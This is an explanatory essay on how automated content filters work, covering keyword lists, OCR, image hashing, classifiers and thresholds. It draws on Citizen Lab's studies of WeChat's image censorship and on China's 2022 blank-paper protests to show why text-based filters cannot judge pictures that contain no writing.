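# Limits of content classifiers that rely on recognising text or symbols

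## How automated filters decide what to block

An automated content filter is a program that checks online posts and lets each one through, removes it or sends it to a human reviewer. Large platforms depend on these filters because people post more than any human staff could review. After a gunman livestreamed his attack on worshippers in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019, users uploaded versions of the video to Facebook at least 1.5 million times in 24 hours. Facebook's filters stopped about 1.2 million of those uploads before anyone could watch them, according to *Algorithmic content moderation* (Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach, 2020). Many filters search for forbidden words or copies of known pictures, so they are poor at catching messages that contain neither.

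In 2022, protesters in China held up blank sheets of white paper, and people who saw the photographs understood them as a protest. A filter checking an uncaptioned photograph of this kind has much less information to use, and how much less depends on the type of filter. Gorwa and colleagues divide automated filtering into matching, where a program compares a post with a stored list of known items, and classification, where a program predicts which category a new post belongs to.

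### Matching words

The simplest filter is a keyword list, which contains forbidden words or combinations that count only when all the words occur together. The program searches a text for each entry and returns a hit or no hit. Companies still sell such filters. For example, Alibaba Cloud, part of the Chinese company Alibaba, lets customers load lists of prohibited words and set rules for matching text against them.

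A simple keyword search for "ass" will also match "association", which a programmer can fix with a better search pattern. Words that are insults in one sentence and harmless in the next are harder to handle, because the list contains only the words, not their context. Someone also has to keep the list up to date as users work out which words are on it and change their spelling to avoid it. A keyword search can't check a photograph without a caption, because there is no text to search.

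Optical character recognition (OCR) lets filters apply keyword lists to images. OCR software converts any writing in an image into ordinary text, as *(Can’t) Picture This* (2018) by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, explains. The same technique is used to make scanned documents editable and to read licence plates. The filter then searches the extracted text for keywords. OCR returns no text from a blank sheet of paper, though it will return the name on a shop sign in the same photograph.

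### Matching pictures

Platforms block known pictures by comparing hashes, which are short codes computed from a file. Keeping a copy of each picture and comparing every upload with it pixel by pixel would be slow, and where the picture shows the abuse of a child, it would also mean passing the picture around. Farid describes the routine in *An Overview of Perceptual Hashing* (2021). Once a person or a program has identified an offending picture, the platform computes its hash and puts it in a database. It then computes the hash of each new upload, compares it with the stored ones, and blocks, reviews or reports whatever matches.

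A cryptographic hash changes completely if the file changes at all. Farid gives the example of a text file containing the title of his article. MD5, a widely used hash function, turns it into a 32-character code beginning 7b2cc72c. Changing the first letter of the title from "A" to "a" produces a code beginning 6df033f2, and no one could tell from the two codes that the files are almost the same. A filter can therefore only usefully check whether two hashes are identical. False matches are extremely rare, but changing a single pixel or removing the metadata that a camera attaches to a file prevents a correct match. This filter would block the blank-sheet photograph only if someone had already listed that exact file.

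A perceptual fingerprint, also called a perceptual hash, is a short description of a picture that stays similar when the picture changes slightly. Ofcom's *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), from the British communications regulator, works through a small one:

1. The program turns the picture grey, shrinks it and divides it into a grid of five squares by five.
2. It averages the brightness within each square.
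3. It gives each square a 1 or a 0, according to whether the square is brighter or darker than the average of all 25.
4. It strings the digits together.

Two pictures can be compared by counting the places where their fingerprints, which are strings of binary digits, differ. This count is called the Hamming distance. *MONET* (2026) describes a large collection of pictures paired with text, from which duplicates were removed using a common fingerprint called pHash. pHash shrinks each picture to 32 by 32 pixels and re-expresses it as a sum of wave patterns running from broad to fine. It keeps the 64 broadest patterns and records whether the strength of each is above or below the median, which gives 64 binary digits.

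A fingerprint deliberately leaves out fine detail, because that is mostly what changes when a picture is resized or recompressed. As a result, it captures the broad layout of a whole image but not what the image shows. In Ofcom's example, two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not match, while two very similar photographs of different hamburgers may match. *MONET* reports this problem with plain backgrounds. The pictures that pHash placed at a distance of 1 out of 64 included a bee, a bird, a motocross rider and a coffee mug, each a small object on a uniform background.

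A photograph dominated by a white rectangle is close to that case. On a five-by-five grid, a sheet with a slogan and the same sheet without one would probably have nearly the same fingerprint, because both appear as a bright patch in front of a darker person. If a platform has listed one photograph of a blank sheet, the filter should catch a resized copy. It will probably miss a new photograph of someone else taken from another angle, and it might block a picture of a whiteboard.

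### Classifiers and multimodal models

A classifier can assess a post without having an earlier copy of it. People first label many examples, for instance as "offensive" or "not offensive", and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers so that its answers match the labels as often as possible. For text, the program may count the words and ignore their order, or it may represent each word with numbers based on the words that usually appear near it, so that words with similar meanings get similar numbers. For pictures, it works from the pixels. The program then compares a new post's features with the patterns it extracted from the examples and assigns the post one or more categories, usually with a score.

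A filter can only assign categories that somebody chose beforehand. Alibaba Cloud's *Image Moderation V2.0 API*, the documentation for a filter that other companies can rent, lists labels for national flags, official uniforms, candles, crowds, "metaphorical memes" and images with too few elements. Our photograph might barely qualify for the last label, which concerns its composition.

A multimodal model interprets more than one kind of input together, here pictures and text. This matters for posts such as memes, where a harmless picture and a harmless line of text can combine to form an insult. The model learns many associations between images and language in training, and an operator can often add written instructions about what to forbid. The output may be a sentence. In a sample result that Alibaba Cloud publishes, the large model describes a black and blue knife with some magazines beside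 it, then assigns the picture to "terrorism and violence". Other services return more compact results. *Old Tricks, New Models* (Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's omni-moderation, which the company describes as built on its general-purpose model GPT-4o, gives one overall yes-or-no flag, plus a yes or no and a score for each category.

A multimodal model shown the photograph could plausibly describe it as "a person holding a blank sheet of paper". It could also connect the sheet with protest if its training covered such protests and the caption, date or place suggested one. The other filters described here could make that connection only if a person had supplied it beforehand.

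Commercial products tend to run several of these filters together. A single response from Alibaba Cloud can contain the text found by OCR, any risk words in that text, any match in the customer's own picture library, the classifier's labels and the large model's description. Tencent Cloud, owned by the company behind the Chinese chat app WeChat, reports separate results for its classifier, object detector, OCR and library of blocked images.

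### Scores, thresholds and errors

Keyword lists and cryptographic hashes give a yes or no. Comparing fingerprints or running a classifier gives a number, so somebody has to choose the threshold at which the program acts. A fingerprinting program declares a match when the distance between two codes is below the threshold, while a program using a classifier acts when the score is above it.

Farid shows the arithmetic with a toy fingerprint consisting of a picture's average red, green and blue values. The distance between two pictures is

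d = √((r₁ − r₂)² + (g₁ − g₂)² + (b₁ − b₂)²).

A photograph of a welder has the fingerprint (92, 88, 73). A recompressed copy might have the fingerprint (91, 88, 73), a distance of 1 from the original. A photograph of a sunflower, at (155, 153, 17), is about 106 away. With a threshold of zero, the filter matches only identical fingerprints and misses the recompressed copy. A threshold of 5 would catch the copy, but a threshold of 110 would also match the sunflower photograph to the welder photograph.

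Changing a filter's threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A false negative is forbidden content that the filter lets through, and a false positive is permitted content that it blocks. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 posts break the rules, and that a classifier scores each post from 0 to 100. The counts below are invented to show a typical pattern.

| Outcome for 1,000 posts | Block at 90 or above | Block at 60 or above |
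|---|---|---|
| Forbidden and blocked | 12 | 18 |
| Forbidden but passed (false negatives) | 8 | 2 |
| Permitted but blocked (false positives) | 5 | 49 |
| Permitted and passed | 975 | 931 |

Lowering the threshold catches six more forbidden posts but also blocks 44 more permitted ones. At the lower setting, the filter blocks only 5% of permitted posts, but these make up 49 of the 67 posts it blocks because permitted posts greatly outnumber forbidden ones.

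Many systems have a middle band for content that people should check. Tencent Cloud's filter returns a score and one of three suggestions, Block, Review or Pass. Alibaba Cloud advises its customers to act at once on high-risk pictures, have people check medium-risk ones, and act on low-risk ones only if they want to miss as little as possible. Customers can move the boundaries. Under Ofcom's *draft guidance on appropriate proportion of human review for intimate image abuse*, a platform that sets its fingerprint matching to miss less should probably have people check a larger share of the matches. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) also recommends human verification where the stakes are high, since two different files can share a fingerprint.

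A filtering service may leave its user to decide what to block. Google's SafeSearch rates pictures from "very unlikely" to "very likely" in categories such as violence. To compare it with other services, Alecci and colleagues had to pick a cut-off, and they counted "likely" and above as unsafe. Another customer could reasonably have picked a different cut-off and got different errors from the same model.

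### Moderation, censorship and who is liable

Content moderation is a platform's checking and removal of posts that break its rules or the law. Censorship is the suppression of expression that a state requires or directs, and private platforms often carry it out. Both can use the same software. An image's fingerprint is a string of digits, and a program matches it the same way whether the image is a stolen intimate photograph or a political cartoon. Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) on detecting intimate image abuse recommends that certain services use hash matching to find it. Citizen Lab's *(Can’t) Picture This 2* (2019) describes how WeChat compares pictures with a list of politically sensitive ones and also uses OCR with a keyword list. The two cases differ in who chose the entries on the list and why.

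Democratic governments, like China's, press platforms to remove material quickly. Gorwa and colleagues point to Germany's NetzDG law and the EU's code of conduct on hate speech, whose deadlines are so short that platforms in effect have to automate. In China the pressure covers political expression much more broadly, and the law sets out the consequences for companies that fail to act.

The relevant law is the Cybersecurity Law, whose amended version took effect on 1 January 2026. In the English translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Article 49 requires companies to manage what their users publish. A company that discovers prohibited information must immediately stop its transmission, take measures such as deletion, prevent it from spreading, keep records and report it to the authorities. Under Article 52, officials who find such information can order the company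 to remove it. Fines under Article 69 start at RMB 50,000 and reach RMB 10 million where the consequences are exceptionally severe, in which case the managers responsible also face fines of up to RMB 1 million. The authorities can also close the service or revoke its licence.

Citizen Lab uses the term "intermediary liability" for this arrangement, in which the state holds companies responsible for what their users say. Fang Yu, commenting on the amendment for the Chinese news site Huanqiu, notes that it increased platforms' liability for failing in their duty to patrol content. Article 49 covers what a company "discovers" and does not require it to install a filter. But a company that has hundreds of millions of users and could lose its licence will want to discover prohibited posts early, so private firms build filters, buy them or sell them to one another. Article 69 penalises platforms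 for leaving prohibited posts up but not for taking permitted ones down, which gives companies good reason to prefer the second column of the table above.

### Marks, depiction and meaning

Article 13 of the National People's Congress' *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China (Amended in 2025)* (2025) forbids people to use the network to endanger national honour and interests, incite subversion of state power, or spread false information that disturbs the economic and social order. These prohibitions describe what a post means or does, and the law does not list words to block. A company therefore has to translate them into something a program can check, and much of their meaning can be lost in the process.

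The *marks* in a post are distinct from what they *depict* and from what the post *means* to its audience. The marks are the characters or pixels. In the photograph, they form a pale, roughly rectangular patch among darker ones. They depict a person holding a sheet of paper. To an audience that remembers the protests, the picture may mean that people are not allowed to say some things.

Keyword lists, hashes and fingerprints operate on marks, such as letters, lines and colours. An image classifier uses the marks to estimate which of its fixed categories a picture depicts. Only a multimodal model can produce a statement about meaning by itself, and that statement may be wrong. A filter that operates on marks can still block a picture because of its meaning if a person has interpreted the picture and put it on the list. Citizen Lab documented WeChat blocking a cartoon of an empty chair, a symbol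 of the Nobel laureate Liu Xiaobo, after his death in 2017. A program that matches pictures needs no information about Liu to block a copy of that cartoon, but a person had to know about him to see why it belonged on a list.

The same picture can also mean different things in different posts. A stationery shop might advertise its paper with the same photograph of a blank sheet that a protester posted. A filter that receives only the picture and applies one fixed rule to it has to block both posts or allow both.

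## Reading text in pictures and matching known pictures

The most detailed public account of a working image filter concerns Tencent's chat app WeChat, which had about a billion users at the time. Citizen Lab researchers had no access to the filter's code, so in 2018 they worked out how it operated by posting pictures and recording which ones disappeared. They ran further tests in 2019 and 2020. Tencent may well have changed the filter since, but the results are still useful because many filters share the same steps, and each step discards something that a person would see in the picture.

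The 2018 tests covered WeChat Moments, a feed in which users share pictures with their contacts. The researchers posted a picture from an account registered abroad and checked after 60 seconds whether an account registered to a mainland Chinese phone number could see it. Blocked pictures usually vanished within 5 to 30 seconds. WeChat gave no notice, and the poster could still see the picture. Each test showed only whether a picture was blocked, so the researchers took pictures they knew were blocked, changed one property at a time and inferred how the filter worked from the changes that got a picture through.

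They found two filters, one using OCR with a keyword list and the other using a list of banned pictures.

### Turning a picture into keywords

To extract text from a picture, most OCR programs first convert the picture to grey. The conversion replaces each pixel's red, green and blue values with a single brightness value, which discards the hue. Two colours that look very different to a person can have the same brightness, and a word written in one on a background of the other then disappears.

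Citizen Lab made 150 images whose text differed from the background in colour but not in brightness. Each contained between 1 and 25 keyword combinations that WeChat normally blocked, and all 150 passed the filter. Unusual colours alone do not explain this, because in an earlier trial the filter blocked most of the images whose coloured text also differed from the background in brightness.

The next step in most OCR programs is thresholding, which turns every grey pixel either black or white. Some programs use one cut-off for the whole picture, which can fail when the lighting is uneven. If part of the picture is very dark, pale writing elsewhere may turn white along with the paper behind it. Other programs calculate a separate cut-off for each pixel from the pixels around it. The researchers uploaded an image whose text would disappear under a single cut-off. Tesseract.js, an open-source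 OCR program, found no text in it, but WeChat blocked it, so a weakness in one OCR program need not exist in another. WeChat's software therefore either adjusted its cut-off across the picture or skipped thresholding altogether.

After thresholding, the picture is a collection of black shapes, and the software has to group the ones that belong to the same character. The letter "i" consists of two unconnected shapes, and a Chinese character can consist of many more. Programs try combinations of neighbouring shapes and keep those that most resemble characters. A person can read a shop sign made of separate light bulbs because the overall outline is familiar, but a program that builds characters from their parts may never arrive at that outline.

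To test this step, the researchers broke the text into many small fragments, using two patterns and 25 images for each. With one pattern, 23 images passed the filter, and with the other, all 25 did. The two that failed were crowded images with 25 keyword combinations. They may have failed because the smaller type left fewer fragments in each character, or because more keywords gave the filter more chances to find one. The OCR service that Tencent sold to other companies often extracted the same text, especially from larger images, so this weakness also depended on the software.

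The program then classifies each group of shapes as a particular character, usually with a model trained on examples. This step discards the typeface, size and handwriting, and a filter that keeps only the best guess also loses how close the second-best guess was. Citizen Lab discussed this step but did not test it. Researchers had found ways to make image classifiers give wrong answers, but even the least demanding of these methods needed the classifier's scores for several possible answers, and WeChat revealed only whether the picture had disappeared.

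Finally, the filter searches the extracted text for keyword combinations, such as "1989" together with "democracy movement". Because this step uses only the text, a photograph of a banner and a scan of a history book would both match if they contained those two phrases.

In April 2018 the researchers put 876 keyword combinations into images. WeChat was blocking all of them at the time when people typed them in group chats, but only 309 (35%) triggered the image filter. Tencent evidently kept a separate list for pictures. The share also varied a good deal by subject:

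| Subject of the keywords | Tested | Blocked in images |
|---|---|---|
| Specific events, mostly the 1989 Tiananmen protests | 17 | 14 |
| Power struggles within the Communist Party | 64 | 40 |
| Xi Jinping | 258 | 101 |
| Criticism of the government | 194 | 59 |

The other 567 combinations count as false negatives only if the chat list is the standard. The software could probably extract most of them, but nobody had put them on the list for pictures. The sample came entirely from the chat list, so the test could not reveal combinations that Tencent blocked only in pictures.

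The pass rates of 92% to 100% apply to images that researchers designed around a particular weakness, so they don't show how often WeChat missed ordinary photographs of banners or screenshots of text. Citizen Lab found that the filter could generally extract text of varying legibility in a range of settings. In *Service-Level Censorship*, part of a 2025 report on China's internet controls for the magazine ChinaFile, Batke and Edelson write that WeChat's image checks defeated the once popular trick of placing text over a picture. A filter like this would probably find a handwritten slogan in a photograph.

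### Matching against a list of pictures

WeChat's other filter could block pictures without text. It usually took no more than 10 seconds, less time than the OCR filter, which suggests that it needed less computing. Citizen Lab considered whether Tencent had trained a classifier to recognise kinds of picture, such as portraits of the dissident Liu Xiaobo, or kept a list of particular pictures and compared each upload with them.

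Tencent sold a classifier for screening pictures, with categories that included guns, knives, fire and public gatherings. The researchers took the sample pictures from Tencent's advertising and posted them on WeChat, and none of them disappeared. WeChat was therefore probably not using that product, but it could have been using a different classifier with political categories.

As a more general test, the researchers flipped pictures from left to right, which moves almost every pixel but leaves the subject unchanged. Mirroring had little effect on Tencent's commercial classifier, which labelled a picture of knives as "knives" with 98% confidence and the mirrored version with 99%. But when the researchers mirrored 15 pictures that WeChat blocked, all 15 passed.

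Inverting the colours, as in a photographic negative, has roughly the opposite effect. It changes the value of almost every pixel but leaves the outlines where they were. Only 4 of the 15 pictures passed when the researchers inverted them. Two other changes fit the same pattern.

| Change to the picture | Same subject? | Outlines in the same place? | Passed, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirrored | Yes | No | 15 |
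| Turned on its side | Yes | No | 15 |
| Colours inverted | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| Reduced to pure black and white | Yes | Mostly | 2 |

A classifier that recognised what a picture shows should have caught at least some of the mirrored pictures. If anything, it should have had more trouble with the negatives, which look unlike ordinary photographs. WeChat's filter did the reverse, as one would expect if it compared the layout of each upload with the layouts of stored pictures. Fifteen pictures is a small sample, but the mirrored ones all gave the same result. The finding rules out a general judgement about the scene as the reason these pictures disappeared, though other parts of the system may still have used machine learning. A trained model could have computed the fingerprints, for example.

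The researchers never identified the exact fingerprint. A 2016 document on the website of the chip maker Intel described how Intel and Tencent had made Tencent's filter faster. The program smoothed and resized a picture, computed its fingerprint and compared it with those of illegal pictures. From the code samples, Citizen Lab inferred that the program divided the picture into a three-by-three grid and counted the pixels in four brightness bands within each part, giving 36 numbers. But inverting a picture changes those counts drastically, and 11 of the 15 inverted pictures stayed blocked. A 2008 Tencent patent described a method based on outlines, which fits the results better, but it then converted the fingerprint into an MD5 hash. A tiny difference between two pictures would therefore have prevented a match, whereas WeChat's filter tolerated quite large differences.

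Blocking did not depend on outlines alone either. Thirteen pictures stayed blocked when the researchers reduced them to black and white, but only four of those stayed blocked when the researchers also inverted them.

The filter also compared whole pictures. It could find a banned picture inside a larger blank area, but failed once the researchers filled enough of that area with other material. A photograph of someone holding up a print of a banned picture would therefore probably have passed, because the print would be a small part of a new scene.

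Platforms elsewhere use the same general method. PhotoDNA, which Microsoft developed in 2009 to find images of child sexual abuse, converts a picture to greyscale, shrinks it to 400 by 400 pixels, divides it into parts and takes measurements from them. It then calculates the distance between those measurements and the stored ones, as *Do You See What I See?* (2022) explains. *Digital Fingerprinting on Multimedia* (2024) cites reports that more than 70 companies use PhotoDNA. Many others use PDQ, a fingerprint based on pHash that Facebook released in 2019 for anyone to use. All these programs can detect only pictures close to known ones, as *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021) notes.

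For a censor, the flexibility of a list may outweigh this limit. An employee can add any picture as soon as it starts to spread or an official complains. Tencent would have struggled to train a classifier on a category as vague and changeable as "pictures that could get the company into trouble".

Fingerprints and OCR can also correct each other's mistakes. *PIXELMOD* (2024) describes a system for finding copies of misleading images on Twitter. Earlier systems used strict distance thresholds to avoid false matches, so they missed more altered copies. PIXELMOD uses a looser threshold, extracts the text from each pair of similar pictures and rejects pairs whose text differs too much. Such a check should separate a sheet with a slogan from the same sheet without one, even if their fingerprints are nearly identical, but it has no text to compare when both sheets are blank.

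### Filling the list

For its 2019 study, Citizen Lab collected images from public WeChat articles that had disappeared over six months. To find out which pictures Tencent had banned, the researchers uploaded them to Qzone, a Tencent blogging service that seemed to use a similar filter. Qzone blocked 220 of them, including a few duplicates. When the researchers posted 29 of the blocked pictures to WeChat Moments, 24 disappeared there too.

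Of the 212 distinct pictures, 75 concerned the Chinese government and 60 concerned particular events, most of them recent. The largest group of event pictures, 24, related to a scandal at China's Supreme People's Court that had broken only in December 2018. Nearly all of these were copies of one letter, in which a judge allegedly accused the chief justice of interfering in a case. A list of known pictures is well suited to catching a single document that many people copy and repost.

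The researchers also noticed that when WeChat had removed an article, the filter often blocked every picture in it, including harmless ones. They suspected that Tencent took many of the pictures on its blocklist from articles it had already censored. Batke and Edelson report that Chinese companies get official instructions about specific cases but mostly have to compile their own lists of banned words and pictures. Either way, a picture can go on the list only after somebody has objected to it or to the article around it.

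### Checking pictures fast enough for chat

On Moments, a picture could stay visible for several seconds while the filters checked it. In a chat, people expect a picture to arrive at once. OCR and fingerprint matching were too slow for that, so WeChat used cryptographic hashes, which a computer can calculate very quickly. It can also look up a hash directly, without measuring how far the new picture is from each banned one.

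In 2019 the procedure was as follows:

1. WeChat's server computed the MD5 hash of the picture file.
2. If the hash was in an index of banned files, the server did not deliver the picture.
3. If the hash was not in the index, the server delivered the picture and put it in a queue for the slower OCR and fingerprint checks.
4. If either check found a match, WeChat added the file's hash to the index and blocked the file the next time someone sent it.

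Citizen Lab observed this from outside. When the researchers sent a banned picture in a file with a new hash, it arrived the first time, but the same file no longer got through seconds later.

Citizen Lab's researchers confirmed that the index used MD5 by exploiting a known flaw that lets someone construct two different files with the same hash. After about five hours of computing, they had a picture commemorating Liu Xiaobo and a copy of Citizen Lab's logo with the same MD5 hash. They sent the picture and then the logo, and WeChat blocked the logo. Nothing in the logo was objectionable, so the shared hash must have been the reason.

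Once the slow checks had caught a file, WeChat kept its hash in an index of banned files and could block later copies without repeating the checks. It had no similar index for harmless files, so it checked those again. Any change to a banned file gave it a new hash that was not in the index, but the slower filters tolerated some changes and could add the new hash within seconds. WeChat's Android app also re-encoded some pictures before sending them, which gave the same hash to files that looked identical but differed in their hidden data. This made the index more effective.

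Some pictures got through because Tencent chose to allow them. Of 111 banned pictures that the researchers tested, WeChat blocked 107 both on Moments and in group chats, but only 36 in chats between two people. Citizen Lab attributes the difference to Tencent considering private conversations less risky. An outsider who saw a picture arrive in a private chat could easily have concluded that the filter had failed to recognise it.

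Part of this account was out of date within months. Citizen Lab's *We Chat, They Watch* (2020) describes a test using 60 new files made from one banned cartoon about Liu. None had ever passed through WeChat, so their hashes could not have been in the index, but WeChat still blocked 49 on the first attempt. By the end of 2019 it could evidently stop many new files before delivery, although the test does not show how. All 60 files showed the same picture, so the result may not apply to other banned images. WeChat could not yet do this with text documents, as more than 100 new ones containing banned keywords all arrived the first time the researchers sent them.

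The same study found that WeChat was also using files sent by people outside China to fill the index. The researchers sent 60 new files between accounts registered abroad, and WeChat delivered them normally. When they then sent the files to an account registered in China, WeChat blocked all 60, compared with 49 when they skipped the first step. They repeated the test with 20 pairs of pictures, each made up of a banned picture and a harmless one with the same MD5 hash. After they sent the banned pictures between foreign accounts, WeChat blocked all 20 harmless pictures when they were sent to China. It blocked none of them when the researchers had not sent the banned pictures first.

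No public test of WeChat's image filter since January 2020 seems to be as detailed as these, so nobody outside Tencent can say with confidence whether a mirrored picture would still pass. Batke and Edelson write that Chinese platforms still generally rely on keyword lists for automated censorship, now with more machine learning, and that people review what the software can't settle. The livestreaming company Huya described list matching for live video in its filing for 2020 to American regulators, saying that its software compared images, sound and text with databases in real time before passing material to human reviewers.

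In *AI-tocracy*, Cao, Li and Yue (2025) studied an automated censorship system sold by a leading Chinese internet company and found that its decisions differed notably from those of human censors. Their study concerns text, which gives software more to analyse than a wordless picture does. Newer models may be better at interpreting pictures. According to the Human Rights Foundation's summary of *The party's AI* (2025), a report by the Australian research institute ASPI, Chinese large language models censor politically sensitive images as well as text. A model refusing to discuss a picture differs from a platform removing it, but both require software to interpret the image.

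### The protest videos of November 2022

On 24 November 2022, a fire killed ten people in an apartment block in Urumqi, in north-western China. Many Chinese people believed COVID-19 restrictions had trapped the victims inside, which the government denied. Within days, crowds protested in several cities, and videos of the protests spread on WeChat and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok.

Seven months earlier, censors had faced an easier target. On 22 April, a WeChat user published a video that set audio recordings from Shanghai's lockdown against black-and-white footage of the city. The internet regulator ordered platforms that night to remove the video and related content everywhere, according to Global Voices' *The censorship of Shanghai citizens in lockdown sparks an uproar* (2022). Angry users reposted it on a large scale. But every copy came from one original, so once a platform had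 fingerprinted that video, it could check new uploads against it and also fingerprint any altered version that slipped through.

In November, hundreds of demonstrators and onlookers were filming, and each phone produced a different video. In the New York Times article *Protests stretch censor laws* (Mozur, Xiao and Liu, 2022), Xiao Qiang, who studies internet freedom at the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out that this is much harder for an algorithm to screen than one viral video. A platform may need only one entry on its list, plus a few for altered versions, to catch a video uploaded a million times, but it may need a thousand entries for a march filmed by a thousand people, and somebody has to find each video before adding it.

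One entry would not cover every recording of the same event, because a fingerprint records the layout of a particular image. PhotoDNA's version for video, for instance, fingerprints selected frames. If two people on opposite sides of a street film the same protester at the same moment, she may appear on the left in front of a shop in one frame and on the right in front of a police van in the other, so the two layouts have little in common. In 2018, mirroring an image was enough to defeat WeChat's matching, and a new camera position changes a picture far more.

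The videos shared some features that a different filter could have used. Several people may have recorded the same chant, which speech recognition could turn into text for a keyword search. OCR could read street signs, such as those on the Shanghai road named after Urumqi where protesters gathered. The authorities took those signs down the next day. Both methods work only if the recording is clear enough and the words are on a list, so they would miss a silent crowd holding blank paper.

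Mozur and colleagues report that users also altered the videos by turning clips on their side, adding visual effects and filming a screen while a video played on it. Some of this plausibly worked, since all 15 banned pictures in Citizen Lab's 2018 tests passed when the researchers turned them sideways. But those tests used still pictures on Moments, four years earlier. The news reports don't include controlled tests, so we can't use them to separate the effect of the alterations from the effect of having so many originals.

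Other observers put more weight on the number of posts. Joshua Kurlantzick of the Council on Foreign Relations told Semafor, a news site, that the censors were probably "caught unaware by the scale" and were people who had to sleep. In The World's *China's tech weapons roll in to quell demonstrations, identify protesters* (2023), Robert Potter, co-founder of a security company, described the censorship system as a patchwork of separately built parts that works best locally. These explanations are compatible with Xiao's. List matching copes with large numbers of uploads better than the other parts of a censorship system, provided that the uploads are copies. Each new recording that matches nothing on the list has to go to a classifier or a person, so a flood of originals takes up more human attention than a flood of copies. All of this is expert judgement from outside the platforms, and none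 of these reports gives the number of videos the filters missed or the reasons they missed them.

Most of the videos did not last long. Soo (2022), in *Chinese users work to save protest content against massive censorship*, reported for the Associated Press that clips from Shanghai stayed on WeChat for only a few minutes. Citizen Lab had found that banned pictures lasted 5 to 30 seconds. The videos may have lasted longer because somebody first had to notice each new one, but this is weak evidence, since video may also take longer to process. Some users had time to save clips and send them on, but one woman in Beijing told Soo that she saw no mention of the protests in her WeChat feed and learned of them through Instagram, which China blocks.

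Han Rongbin, a political scientist at the University of Georgia, told Soo that the censors were overwhelmed only briefly, while they studied what was happening and added it to the material they censored. Freedom House's *China's Protesters Need the Global Internet, Pandemic Censorship* (2023) also found that platforms struggled with the volume at first and then caught up. The regulator ordered social media companies to hire more censors, who could identify new recordings that were not yet on any list.

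## Messages without text: the blank sheet of paper

Many people in those recordings were holding up blank sheets of A4 paper. By then protesters had carried blank signs for more than fifty years, at first for reasons unrelated to software. In 1969, students at University of Toronto Schools, a Canadian secondary school, held a "Protest for Nothing" with blank placards and a blank sheet as their list of demands.

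In a Soviet joke that the psychologist Steven Pinker tells in *Why Authoritarians Fear Common Knowledge*, the KGB arrest a man for handing out leaflets in a Moscow railway station, then discover that the leaflets are blank. When they demand to know what this means, he replies, "What is there to write? It's so obvious!" Some of the Chinese protesters of 2022 told the New York Times that this joke had inspired them, according to Actipedia's *China's Creative Acts of Protest*.

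Hong Kong protesters took up blank paper in 2020, when Beijing imposed a national security law on the city. The local government had said that the slogan "Liberate Hong Kong, revolution of our times" called for separatism or subversion, which could now bring a long prison sentence. A 50-year-old man who gave his name as Leung held up a blank sheet at a lunchtime protest. He told Reuters that nobody needed to write the slogans down because everyone knew them by heart (quoted in a reader's comment on the Language Log blog post *The ultimate protest against censorship*, 2022). Protesters also expected that carrying blank paper would let them tell a court they had never advocated anything subversive, according to *Here's why protesters in China are holding up blank pieces of paper* (Prakash, 2022).

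The Chinese protests of November 2022 also began with an argument about permitted words. As Thornton (2023) recounts in *The A4 Movement*, officials at a media college in Nanjing allegedly took down posters commemorating the victims of the Urumqi fire because the posters broke rules on content. A student then stood in silence holding a blank sheet of paper. When a man snatched it from her, she kept her arms raised as if still holding it. A video spread quickly, and crowds in Beijing and Shanghai copied the gesture. Over that weekend, people held protests and vigils in at least 39 cities. Richardson (2025) reports in *China’s ‘White Paper’ Protests* that police arrested more than 100 people over the protests.

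### How a blank sheet carries a message

A blank placard has no words, so the viewer has to work out its message from the situation. A person is standing in a public place and clearly means to hold the sheet where a slogan would normally be. The viewer knows which slogans would get someone into trouble there that week and concludes that the protester would have written one of them. This depends on what the viewer already knows, so someone who had never heard of the fire, the lockdowns or the censorship would not understand the message.

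Knowing what the protester left out explains only part of the effect, because people in Shanghai already knew that lockdowns were unpopular but lacked knowledge of what others knew. Pinker distinguishes private knowledge, where two people each know something, from common knowledge, where each also knows that the other knows it, knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end. Nobody can think through an endless chain, but a conspicuous public event can create common knowledge instantly.

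The difference affects whether people are willing to protest. A woman who is angry about the lockdowns may stay at home because she thinks her neighbours are loyal to the government. Even if she suspects that they are angry too, she has no reason to expect them on the street on the same evening, and she could face the police alone. In a crowd holding blank paper, she can see the other protesters and see that they see her. Xiao Qiang, the Berkeley researcher, said that the authorities understood the message too: "If you hold a blank sheet, then everyone knows what you mean."

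Someone who comes across a photograph of a protest in a feed learns that one person has protested, but not how many of their own neighbours have seen the same picture. A crowd probably makes it clearer that others have seen the message too. Repetition online helps show that many people are taking part. Quartz, a news site, reported that WeChat feeds filled with white squares and that users made blank squares their profile pictures. Han Rongbin, the political scientist, told Soo that censorship "doesn't have to be perfect to be effective." A platform can weaken the message by hiding most copies from search and from other people's feeds, because those who do see one may then think it is an isolated case.

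The message is also vague. Anthropology News describes protesters who did not know what to chant. Some cursed Xi Jinping and called for his removal, while others feared that this would give the police an excuse and wanted only an end to the COVID-19 restrictions. Blank paper let them protest together without agreeing on a demand. Similarly, in 1970 the choreographer Anna Halprin's dancers paraded through San Francisco with blank placards so that each onlooker could imagine a slogan. A sufficiently capable program might decode a coded sentence, but a blank sheet has no original text to recover, and two people in the same crowd could have filled in different words.

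### The argument from empty text

A filter that looks for forbidden words therefore seems unable to do anything about such a picture. To set out the argument, let *x* be a picture, *t*(*x*) the text that OCR finds in it, *g* the rule that decides whether to pass or block that text, and ε the empty text.

1. The filter decides from the extracted text alone, so its decision on any picture is *g*(*t*(*x*)).
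2. A photograph *b* of a blank sheet contains no text, so *t*(*b*) = ε.
3. A holiday photograph *h* contains no text either, so *t*(*h*) = ε.
4. The decision on both pictures is therefore *g*(ε), and the filter must treat them alike.

The operator can choose *g*(ε), the filter's decision on empty text, but the same decision applies to every picture without writing. Passing empty text lets through pictures of blank-sheet protests, while blocking it also removes people's photos of holidays, pets and dinners. If one textless picture in 10,000 showed a blank-sheet protest, the operator would have to block the other 9,999 to stop it.

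Neither a longer keyword list nor a powerful language model would help, because the filter would get the same empty text from both pictures. Even a filter that decided at random would have to block both with the same probability. Better OCR wouldn't help either, because a blank sheet has no words to find. It could have helped when WeChat's filter missed text that matched its background in brightness, since those images did contain words.

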